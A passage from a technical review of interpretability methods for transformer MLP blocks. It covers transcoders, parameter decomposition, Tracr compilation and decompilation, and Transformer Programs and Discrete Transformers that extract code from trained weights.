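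The LayerNorm step may also have undone part of the benefit. The softmax shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can enlarge it again when nothing stronger is present. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in weak activations, which fitted a neuron's apparent meaning much less often after LayerNorm than before it. Although some features had become easier to read, others may have become harder to notice. The researchers later added a note saying they had grown more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

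### Substitutes for a trained MLP

Changing the architecture doesn't help with models that already exist, so for these researchers often train a transcoder, the kind of wide, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP that Turner and colleagues used. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks. Interpretable features usually combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so circuits traced through the original neurons tend to become unmanageably large. A transcoder replaces those neurons with units that are each meant to have one meaning.

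A transcoder can produce the same outputs as the original MLP by a different method. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's transcoders broke addition into "lookup table" features. One feature, for instance, recognised the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and produced an answer ending in 5. A full table for last digits would need up to 100 entries, one for each pair. The model itself may instead arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them.

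Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLP with a sum of small matrices that switch on only when needed:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

For each transform t, the first factor measures whether the input meets a condition, and the matrix UₜVₜ then acts on the whole input. If digits lay on a circle, a transform that switched on for "add 9" could rotate every starting digit by nine steps, so one transform could replace ten table entries.

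On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the smallest of these mixtures reproduced the MLP's output more accurately than transcoders that had the same number of active units and were trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The units are not equivalent, however, because a transcoder unit writes in one direction, while a single transform can write in as many as 512. In another model, the mixtures also matched the MLP's response to small input changes better than transcoders did, and the transcoders got worse on this test as they grew.

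It was usually easy to see when a transform switched on, for example at full stops or in Spanish text, but harder to work out what its matrix did. Some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried information from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues present the method as unfinished.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object to all these substitutes. A transcoder or a mixture of transforms has a different functional form from the original network, so an explanation of the substitute is hard to relate to the network's own weights and nonlinearities. That makes it difficult to work out which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The objection does not apply to a model trained with bilinear layers, because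 the readable block is part of the model itself.

The researchers, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead split each original weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called components. Each component reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A remainder term makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. A separate network estimates which components matter for each token. Training reduces the number of components estimated to matter, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when the others are weakened or removed.

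Removing all the supposedly unimportant components together is too weak a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one component adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, although deleting either one alone would. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to be preserved under many different combinations of deletions, including combinations that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

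They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were ever used, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The number in use stayed roughly constant when they gave the method up to four times as many components, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones as they grew. As a proof of concept, they also used the components to edit the model's weights to change how it predicts emoticons.

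The decomposition is still far from a complete account of the model. Keeping only the components marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The output stayed fairly close to the original when an optimiser had 20 steps to find harmful deletions, but it broke down at 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every such attack, and it is unclear how much resistance is enough. Under the usual training objectives, the method used fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but that advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched.

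Their study of one sentence shows how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six components left on, the probability rises to 0.895. These components form two paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. But when the optimiser chose which of the other components to restore, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit selected to withstand such choices needed 150 components, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six components are enough to produce the word, but the model also relies on others to suppress competing answers.

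In an MLP block, the method splits the matrices before and after the nonlinear function but leaves the function itself in place. The researchers use gradients to measure how one component affects another through this function. Gradients describe the effect of small changes around one input, so the components can show which parts of the MLP's weights matter but do not provide a general rule for how those parts combine. The researchers list a fuller description of these nonlinear interactions as a priority for future work.

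### Restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1

Another way to simplify an MLP is to restrict its weights to a few values. Engineers already do this to save memory. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tested whether it also makes networks easier to read. Modular addition has simple step-by-step solutions, so a network with discrete weights might have learned one of them instead of using waves.

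Li trained a one-layer transformer with the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues' network, also on addition modulo 113. A binary version limited the weights in most layers to −1 or 1, and a ternary version also allowed 0. Both learned to answer withheld pairs, and both represented numbers with a few key frequencies, as the ordinary network does. The binary network was noisier, and quadratic formulas in a single frequency explained its neurons less well than those of an ordinary network. The ternary network fell in between. Li concluded that the restricted networks were, if anything, harder to interpret.

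Li did not establish which algorithm the networks used, and tried only a basic method for training discrete weights. The first and last matrices also kept ordinary decimal weights, because training failed without them. The networks could therefore still store each number's position on a circle precisely before the restricted layers.

Even a fully ternary MLP might not be readable. Network A from the first section, which computes the maximum of two numbers, uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. It is easy to follow because it has only three neurons and two named inputs. Li's MLP had 512 neurons and 128 unlabelled inputs, and sums of that many terms can approximate a wave even if every weight is −1 or 1. Limiting the weights therefore does not comparably limit the operations that the neurons can carry out together.

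## The case for a short list of operations, and tests with a known answer

Other researchers limit the primitive operations an explanation may use, rather than limiting the MLP's weights as Li did. They choose these operations in advance, then look for the one that matches the MLP.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose an MLP block receives two quantities, each with 8 possible values, and returns one of 8 possible answers. There are 64 input pairs, which allows 8⁶⁴ possible functions, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. A block with enough neurons can compute any of these functions, so knowing that an MLP produced the answers doesn't rule out any of them.

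A researcher might test an explanation on 60 of the 64 pairs and find no mistakes. Each of the other four pairs could still have any of eight answers, so 8⁴ = 4,096 functions fit the tests, and the block computes only one of them. Testing the last four pairs would identify that function, but the result might be only a table of 64 answers.

If the function has to come from a list of 30, a computer can try them all and rule out any that gives even one wrong answer. The table below shows this with six candidates and a block that computes the maximum of two numbers from 0 to 7.

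| Candidate | Answer for 3 and 5 | Answer for 6 and 2 | First pair that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | **5** | **6** | **None** |
| Second number | 5 | 2 | 6 and 2 |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 3 and 5 |
| Sum modulo 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 and 5 |
| Absolute difference | 2 | 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Product modulo 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 and 5 |

With a list of 30 functions, two input-output pairs are enough to identify the right one here. Without the list, about 10⁵⁶ functions would still fit both pairs. The list also shortens the answer, since naming one of its functions takes about 5 bits, while specifying an arbitrary table of this size takes 192.

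The researcher's choice of test inputs matters. Addition modulo 8 and addition capped at 7 agree on all 36 pairs that add up to 7 or less, so testing only these pairs can't distinguish them. Testing 4 and 4 can, because addition modulo 8 gives 0 and capped addition gives 7.

The method can find the right function only if that function is on the list. If it isn't, every candidate may fail, which at least shows that the list is too short. But a wrong candidate may also pass because the tests missed the inputs on which it fails. A longer list reduces this risk but loses some of the advantage of a short one. The number of candidates also grows quickly when a network carries out several operations in a row. Five operations from a list of 30 can form about 24 million sequences, without counting the different earlier results each operation could use.

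Another problem is that nobody knows the right answer for a trained network. This is partly why the disputes over clocks and pizzas, and over matrices and cosets, have been so hard to settle. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the program first and then building a network that carries it out.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The paper compares doing interpretability research without networks whose workings are already known to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

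One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the program returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first line, an element-wise operation, becomes an MLP block, and the other two become an attention head.

Tracr first converts the program into a graph with one node per operation. It then computes which values each node can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. Next, it translates each node separately into an attention or MLP block, assigns the blocks to layers, joins them into a model and writes out the weight matrices. Every variable gets its own entries in the residual stream. In the example, 12 of the stream's 14 entries hold the input, one holds is_x and one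 holds frac_prevs.

The translation of an element-wise function depends on how the program stores its values. For categories, such as letters, the stream has one entry per possible value, with a 1 in the entry for the current value and a 0 in the others. The MLP then works as a lookup table. If the function has two inputs, the first layer of the MLP represents every possible pair, and the second layer supplies the answers. A neuron can detect the pair x = 3, y = 5, for example, by computing

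ReLU(x₃ + y₅ − 1)

where x₃ is 1 if x is 3, and y₅ is 1 if y is 5. The result is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The neuron's outgoing weights then add 1 to the entry for the correct answer. The block with 8 values per input would need 64 such neurons, and anyone could read its function off their outgoing weights.

For numerical values, the first layer divides the range of possible inputs into buckets, and the second layer gives each bucket an output. The possible values are known in advance, so Tracr places the buckets around them to keep the approximation error small.

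Both methods work for any function, so either the person writing the programs or the training method has to limit the operations. Transformers that learn lookup-table MLPs are an example of a limit set by the training method.

### Recovering the program

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to train a decompiler. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, using five RASP instructions and fixed lists of small functions. They compiled each program into transformer weights, then trained another transformer to predict the programs from the weights. For each part of a line, the decompiler chose from at most 32 options, so it could not output an operation outside the lists.

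They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each part of a program given the correct earlier parts. In the other, it had to continue from its own output.

| Result | With the correct earlier parts | With its own earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Same behaviour as the original | 41% | 73% |
| Program compiles | 60% | 91% |

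The right-hand column shows the more realistic test, because someone decompiling an unknown network would not have part of the correct program. In that test, the decompiler recovered 26% of the programs exactly, or 73% if programs with equivalent behaviour also count.

Equivalent behaviour is a fairly easy standard to meet for random programs. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 input sequences, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the dataset, although only about 5% were duplicates. Some random programs return an empty value at every position, whatever the input. But the decompiler also recovered programs with more complicated behaviour.

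One reconstruction differed from the original because one program used |x| where the other used ReLU(x). Here x came from an instruction that counts positions, so it was never negative, and both functions returned it unchanged. No input to the network can distinguish them. The weights may not distinguish them either, because Tracr builds the MLP around the values that can occur, so two different programs can compile to the same weights. The most accurate description of such a step is that it leaves the number unchanged. Choosing |x| or ReLU(x) from the list would imply a particular treatment of negative numbers, which the network does not determine.

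Thurnherr first used easier programs that contained no element-wise operations and whose attention instructions could only test for equality. The decompiler reproduced up to 40% of these exactly. Restoring the missing operations lowered the figure to about 30%, a smaller drop than Thurnherr had expected, but the training set had also grown from about 120,000 programs to more than 500,000. In earlier runs with 30,000 to 50,000 programs, the decompiler reproduced about 25% without the extra operations and 15% with them. Element-wise operations therefore probably made the task harder than the final figures suggest.

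*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, gives more direct evidence of this. Baker also trained a decompiler on random programs, and kept the list of small functions short because MLP operations are known to be hard to decode. The list contained six comparisons, three logical operations, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Even so, element-wise operations were the hardest part of a program to recover. The decompiler often missed them or chose the wrong function from the list.

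Baker traces many of the misses to the way Tracr combines blocks. If two operations can run in parallel, Tracr may put their neurons in the same MLP, where it is hard to tell how many operations there were. In one typical case, the decompiler missed three element-wise operations that shared layers with other instructions. Some misses were probably unavoidable because Tracr merges consecutive element-wise operations. For example, a program that adds 1 and then adds 2 may compile to a network that adds 3.

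Baker's decompiler predicted 73.04% of program tokens correctly but reproduced only 0.4% of whole programs. Its programs had up to 15 instructions and could be longer than those of Thurnherr and Riesen, and it predicted all parts of a program at once instead of building on its earlier output. Missing one line could also make every later line count as wrong. These differences make it hard to compare the two exact-match figures.

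### Orderly weights and messy ones

The main objection to all these tests is that compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most compiled weights are zero, the rest form regular patterns, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream. Ordinary training produces dense, irregular weights, and features may overlap. A decompiler could therefore do well on these tests by learning Tracr's conventions and still fail on every trained network.

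Thurnherr and Riesen accept this objection and add two others. Their decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled, and a person might still need several minutes to understand a recovered program, even though it has no more than 12 lines. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability method. They also point out that a method might fail on compiled networks because it depends on something only trained networks have.

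Researchers have tried to answer the objection by making planted networks more realistic. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer entries. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 entries as with 14. A compressed sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched those of the compiled version. Their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means a perfect match. The compiled version stored each token's target position as a category, with one entry per position, while the compressed network seemed to use a single number. The planted program therefore no longer described exactly how the network sorted.

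Baker trained networks from random starting weights to imitate a compiled network block by block. The table compares how well decompilers did on all three types of network.

| Type of network | Distinct programs available for training | Tokens correct | Programs at least 70% correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | About 900,000 | 73.04% | 58.41% | 0.4% |
| Squeezed | 150,000 | 66.38% | 38% | 0.3% |
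| Trained to imitate | 71,000 | 60.18% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Token accuracy falls only gradually, but it is a generous measure because many tokens are placeholders for unused arguments. The share of programs that were at least 70% correct fell much further, from 58% to 8%. The smaller training sets, which led to severe overfitting, may explain some of the decline. The setup in the last row also still differs from ordinary training, because each block had a known target to copy. Baker's results therefore leave most of the objection unanswered.

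InterpBench, a newer collection of networks, addresses this better. Its creators retrained compiled networks so that each chosen component keeps its assigned function, and penalized contributions from other components. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that the resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers.

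Khan and colleagues labelled the parts of 84 of these networks, including 120 MLP blocks and 43 attention components. They had four language models investigate each part by looking at its activations, proposing an explanation and testing it with experiments. The models then assigned each part one of five roles. The best model chose the correct role 79% of the time. The highest average score for written descriptions of what each part did was 0.59 out of 1.

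The gap shows the problem with a list that is too coarse. "Mapper" was the correct role for 72 of the 163 parts, so always choosing it would have given 44% accuracy. The role also doesn't specify which function an MLP block applies, so identifying the role correctly doesn't decode the block.

Planted networks can also test whether a method distinguishes between different algorithms for the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 retrained versions of each program and compared the networks' internal representations. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would have shown almost no difference. On a scale where 1 means two groups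 of networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, sorting and counting networks scored 0.01 on average, while different sorting programs scored 0.43.

Training can also produce weights that are more like compiled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. The circuits they found were often easy to follow, but the models were less capable and were still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Huang and colleagues address the objection most directly by extracting programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. A later section covers their work.

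### Lists outside the MLP

A short list of operations helps with decoding an MLP only if it limits the steps inside the MLP. In symbolic regression, for example, a model receives data points and returns a formula that fits them. The formula can contain only a few operators, but the network can find it in any way.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a symbolic-regression transformer and eight of its operators: addition, multiplication, powers, exponentials, logarithms, sine, cosine and tangent. For each operator, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that could still produce the right symbol when they replaced the activity of all other components. They accepted a circuit if it performed within 10 percentage points of the full model, if disabling it reduced performance below 25%, and if it contained no unnecessary parts.

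Van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits using different settings, and 13 met all three criteria on equations not used in the search. One sine circuit had 57 components. The model always ranked sine among its top three predictions when only those components were intact, and never did when they were disabled. Some of the failures had more to do with the test than with the circuit. For addition, the correct symbol stayed in the top three 99% of the time even when van Breda and Acar replaced every component they were studying, so no circuit could have passed the second criterion on that measure.

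The circuits contained between 40% and 78% of the model's components, so each is a long explanation for a single operator. They identify which MLP blocks the model needs to output "sine", but how those blocks recognise a sine wave in the data is still unknown.

Someone reading weights may also rely on an unstated list of familiar answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no way to run them. The classifiers were convolutional networks, not transformers, and Ahmed had trained them and so knew the correct answers. The model did some of the local arithmetic well. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

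But the model also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, the model still found the two groups but gave the classes the wrong names, apparently because it had memorized the usual order. It even answered CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed had scrambled the weights. Most of these results come from single runs, and the model had no special training in reading weights. Ahmed notes that other researchers have fine-tuned language models to read weights, and that these models, with help from external code, predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy.

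A guess from a familiar list is more useful if it can be tested. The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and challenged people to work out what it computed. Its designers built it by hand, with about 2,500 linear layers and whole-number weights, and it returned 0 for almost any text.

A university student soon worked out the last two layers. They compare 16 numbers with 16 stored values. For each number v and stored value s, they compute

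ReLU(v − s − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − s) + ReLU(v − s + 1)

This equals 1 if v = s and 0 for any other whole number, and the network outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. The rest of the network was much harder to decode. The student reduced it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by removing neurons that merely copied values and merging duplicates, but two kinds of automatic solver still failed to find an input that produced a 1. Although the weights were as orderly as those of a compiled network, the student had not worked out the function after days of work.

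The student then guessed that a puzzle designer might choose a hash function, which turns text into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted several common hash functions. The student computed these for a sample text and compared the results with the network's second-to-last layer. Only md5 matched. An md5 code has 128 bits, so a random code has about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of matching, which makes even one matching text strong evidence.

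It did not prove that the network always computes md5. The student found that the network's results differ from md5 for texts longer than 32 characters, and spent two days tracing the difference to an accidental fault in how the first seven layers store the text's length. The function the network computes for those longer texts was neither on the student's list nor in the designers' plan.

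## Transformers trained with restricted MLPs

Two groups of researchers have used training to find a program, rather than compiling one that a person wrote. Their transformers are built so that a computer can write out the trained model as Python code, and both designs restrict the MLP. In Transformer Programs, the earlier design, every MLP amounts to a small table. In the Discrete Transformer, every MLP is a set of tiny networks that each combine two numbers, and a search program looks for a formula that fits each network.

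### MLPs as small tables

Friedman and colleagues divide the residual stream into separate named variables to keep features from overlapping. They store each variable as Tracr stores categories, with one entry for each of its k possible values. Each head or MLP reads a few variables and appends its result as a new one, leaving the old ones unchanged.

Each MLP reads ℓ variables and writes one category. The weights in its hidden layer are as hard to read as those in any other MLP, but there is no need to read them. If each variable has k possible values, the inputs can occur in only k^ℓ combinations, so a computer can run the MLP on all of them and record the outputs in a table. Friedman and colleagues always set ℓ to 2. Two inputs with 8 values each give a table of 64 rows, and two with 16 values give 256. The number of possible values must be small, because a table for two words from a 10,000-word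 vocabulary would have 100 million rows.

The table reproduces the MLP exactly, but it may not be a short explanation. The design limits the MLP's inputs but not the function it computes from them, so any of the 8⁶⁴ possible 64-row tables is allowed.

Some of the learned tables have short descriptions. One program checks whether two types of brackets match. An MLP in its first layer reads the current symbol and the previous one, and outputs 13 if a closing bracket directly follows an opening bracket of the wrong type, as in "(}". A head in the next layer searches for a 13 and passes the information to later positions. The 13 is an arbitrary label, but a reader can work out its meaning from the table and the head that uses it. In another program, an MLP reads the same count twice, so its table reduces to one rule: return 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise.

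### Training by gradually sharpening choices

Gradient descent improves a network through many small changes, but switching from one variable to another is not a small change. Friedman and colleagues therefore start with soft choices, where the MLP's input is a blend of all the variables, with more weight on those with higher scores. Variable i, with score sᵢ, gets a weight proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature that controls how even the blend is.

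The table shows the weights for three variables with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Weight on A (score 2) | Weight on B (score 1) | Weight on C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

While the weights are spread out, gradient descent can adjust the scores a little at a time. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, so each blend gradually turned into a single choice. They also added random noise to the scores, so training occasionally tried lower-scoring options. After training, they kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice and converted the network into code.

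If a poor option gets ahead early in training, the falling temperature can lock it in. Friedman and colleagues trained each network from five random starts and kept the run that did best on validation data.

### What Transformer Programs learned

They tested the design on seven tasks that the creators of RASP used to illustrate the language. Inputs had at most 8 symbols, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The accuracies below are for individual symbols rather than whole sequences, and the program lengths were measured after an automatic clean-up of the code.

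| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100.0% | 160 |
| Sort the symbols | 99.83% | 635 |
| Reverse the sequence | 99.79% | 713 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 733 |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 423 |
| Rank the symbols by frequency | 75.69% | 666 |

Five of the seven programs exceed 99% accuracy, but they are much longer than programs a person would write. A hand-written RASP program for reversing a sequence needs two layers with one attention head each, whereas the best learned program has three layers with eight heads each.

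Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program, with about 300 lines and over 99% accuracy. It used rules of thumb instead of a recognisable sorting method. One head, for example, looks for a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones. If it finds a 1, the program becomes more likely to output 1 in the first or second place. If it finds a 4, the program becomes more likely to output 4 in places three to six. These are reasonable guesses about where a 1 and a 4 end up in a short sorted list.

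The 300 lines also leave out the last step, in which a table of ordinary decimal weights converts the variables into scores for each possible answer. Many rules contribute to each score, as many neurons did to Llama's arithmetic answers. A reader can follow any single rule and still find it hard to see why the rules together give the right order. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive". A program that is highly accurate on a sample of inputs can also still have hidden faults, which later audits such as *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) have looked for.

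Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks, and the difference grew with the size of the problem. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the number of different symbols and the maximum length to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of network. In the hardest setting, the Transformer Program was more than 50 percentage points less accurate than the standard transformer.

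The restriction did not lower performance on a small language task, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. The Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, while a standard transformer scored 70.5. However, the training set had only about 14,000 sentences, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. The result is weak evidence of how restricted networks would perform on tasks that large language models do well.

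### Is the restriction or the training to blame?

A restricted network can fail because no allowed program solves the task, or because training does not find one that does. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks their networks failed to learn.

They examined this for the reversal task with 16 symbols. In the hand-written solution, an attention head finds the length of the sequence, an MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and another head copies the symbol at the resulting position. The researchers set some of these choices by hand before training and left the rest random. The MLP's internal weights always started random. Each row gives the results of three runs.

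| What they set by hand | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Both heads and the MLP's choice of inputs | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Both heads only | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Everything except which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

With both heads in place, the network learned the rest of the solution well, including which variables the MLP should read and the 256-row table for subtraction. With one of the second head's settings left random, it did no better than with no help. So in this case, finding the right attention patterns was harder than training the MLP. This is only one task with three runs per row, but it suggests that much of the gap between this network and standard transformers does not come from the limit on MLPs.

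The choice of operations still matters. Friedman and colleagues built counting into a special kind of attention head, whereas a compiled RASP program uses a head and an MLP together to count. When they removed the counting heads and the MLPs that read counts, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.2% on counting how often each symbol appears, and from 98.4% to 55.9% on counting equally frequent symbols. The bracket programs stayed above 99% accuracy, even though counting unmatched brackets is the natural way to solve that task.

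In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to improve both the training and the attention heads. Their training method gradually moves from the weights described above to weights from sparsemax, a rule that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. At a temperature of 1, sparsemax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 1, 0 and 0. They also let heads mix strict matching with a graded score and added position information to the counting heads.

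Accuracy on ranking by frequency rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894 by their way of counting. The new training method alone made the program shorter but slightly less accurate, at 73.61%. They report their largest gain on counting equally frequent symbols, from 66.78% with the original design to 91.81%. But Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.40% on that task with the original design, so the apparent gain may come from a weak rerun of the older method. Long inputs also remained difficult, and the new version reversed sequences with only 59.35% accuracy when there were 16 symbols and a maximum length of 16.

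### Formulas instead of tables

A table treats its inputs as labels, so it does not use the fact that 5 is close to 6. It also cannot handle quantities such as heights or speeds, which have too many possible values to list. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which is designed for numbers. Its residual stream is a list of individual numbers, and each head or MLP adds new ones to the end.

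For each position, an attention head can only select one earlier or current position and copy a number from it unchanged. The MLP block consists of several sub-MLPs, each of which selects two numbers from the list, passes them through a small hidden layer and outputs one number. The final answer is a weighted sum of everything on the list. Zhang and colleagues train all these selections with the sharpening method of Lai-Dang and colleagues.

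Since each sub-MLP has only two inputs and one output, its output can be plotted as a surface over a plane, and symbolic regression is used to find a formula for that surface. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula of fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. A program called PySR builds candidate formulas from a list of operations such as addition and multiplication, keeps those that fit the data best while staying short, and repeatedly modifies and combines them.

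For attention heads, the researchers instead check whether each head always copies from a fixed number of steps back or copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Some heads fit neither description, but in the benchmark programs these had negligible or no effect on the answer. A computer then starts from the final sum, drops terms with very small weights, and replaces each remaining number with its formula until only the inputs are left.

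Sub-MLPs are limited to two inputs partly to make the formula search easier. On a task that adds numbers modulo 3, the typical error was 0.065 with one input, 0.0003 with two, and 0.003 with four, because more inputs gave PySR more formulas to search through. But on the parity of three bits (whether an odd number of them are 1), the small test network failed with two-input sub-MLPs and succeeded with three-input ones. Two inputs should have been enough, since the network had two layers and could combine two bits in the first, then combine the result with the third bit in the second. Here too, the failure seems to come from training, not from a limit on what the design can express.

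### The exclusive-or program

One of the published programs returns the exclusive-or (XOR) of the last two bits at each position, so its answer should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Write x for the current bit and y for the previous one. Two heads both copy y, and one sub-MLP computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

The answer is then

−0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10y + 0.07y

where y appears twice because each head made its own copy. Nothing here looks like XOR. Multiplying out the brackets gives

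v = 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01

and substituting this into the answer gives

0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01

The published numbers are rounded to two decimal places, which explains the small deviations. The exact formula is x + y − 2xy.

| x | y | Sub-MLP's output v | Answer from the published code | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
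| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

These four rows cover every possible pair of bits, so the program computes XOR. The final sum has to combine the sub-MLP's output with x and y, so the sub-MLP does not compute XOR alone.

The formula describes the sub-MLP as multiplying x by y, which goes beyond the evidence. A small ReLU network cannot multiply in general, because it is linear within each region of its inputs. Many formulas match XOR on the four possible pairs of bits. For example, |x − y| does, and two ReLUs can compute it exactly. The two formulas differ only on other inputs, such as x = y = ½, where the first gives ½ and the second gives 0. The network never receives such inputs, so the published formula is a correct feature-map for the task but weak evidence about what the neurons compute.

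### The comparison with MIPS

The standard of comparison is MIPS, a method for recurrent networks that Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opening the AI black box*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. Here, one MLP updates the hidden state and another turns it into an answer. The researchers did not specially restrict these MLPs, but they searched for the smallest network that learned each task perfectly.

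After training, MIPS simplifies the network's weights, groups the hidden states into clusters, and tries to label the clusters with whole numbers or bits. If the labeling works, each MLP becomes a table that maps whole numbers to whole numbers, and MIPS looks for a formula that fits the table. For tables that are not linear, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from ten operations.

The resulting code can be correct but odd. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input number, and returns 884 minus the result. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The later journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), presents MIPS as a proof of concept.

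Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The programs they extracted were perfect on 20. The table lists the other four, with the typical size of the program's error and of the trained network's error (calculated here as the square root of its published training loss).

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer, accuracy | Program's error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
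| Binary addition | Solved | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| Balanced brackets | Failed | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary division by 3 | Failed | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Particle in a magnetic field | Failed | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so the extracted programs seem to be about as wrong as the networks they came from. On these tasks, the restricted transformer never learned the right rule. By contrast, all 30 of MIPS's failures occurred after a network had learned the task, because Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their recurrent networks could not learn. Restricting the MLPs before training makes the result easier to read but makes training harder.

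The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, where MIPS does not apply. On cumulative tasks, it had an advantage over a recurrent network because it produces its answers in sequence and can use earlier ones as input. To compute a running total, it only has to add the next number to its last answer, while a recurrent network has to learn how to store the total.

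### Which tasks were in the benchmark

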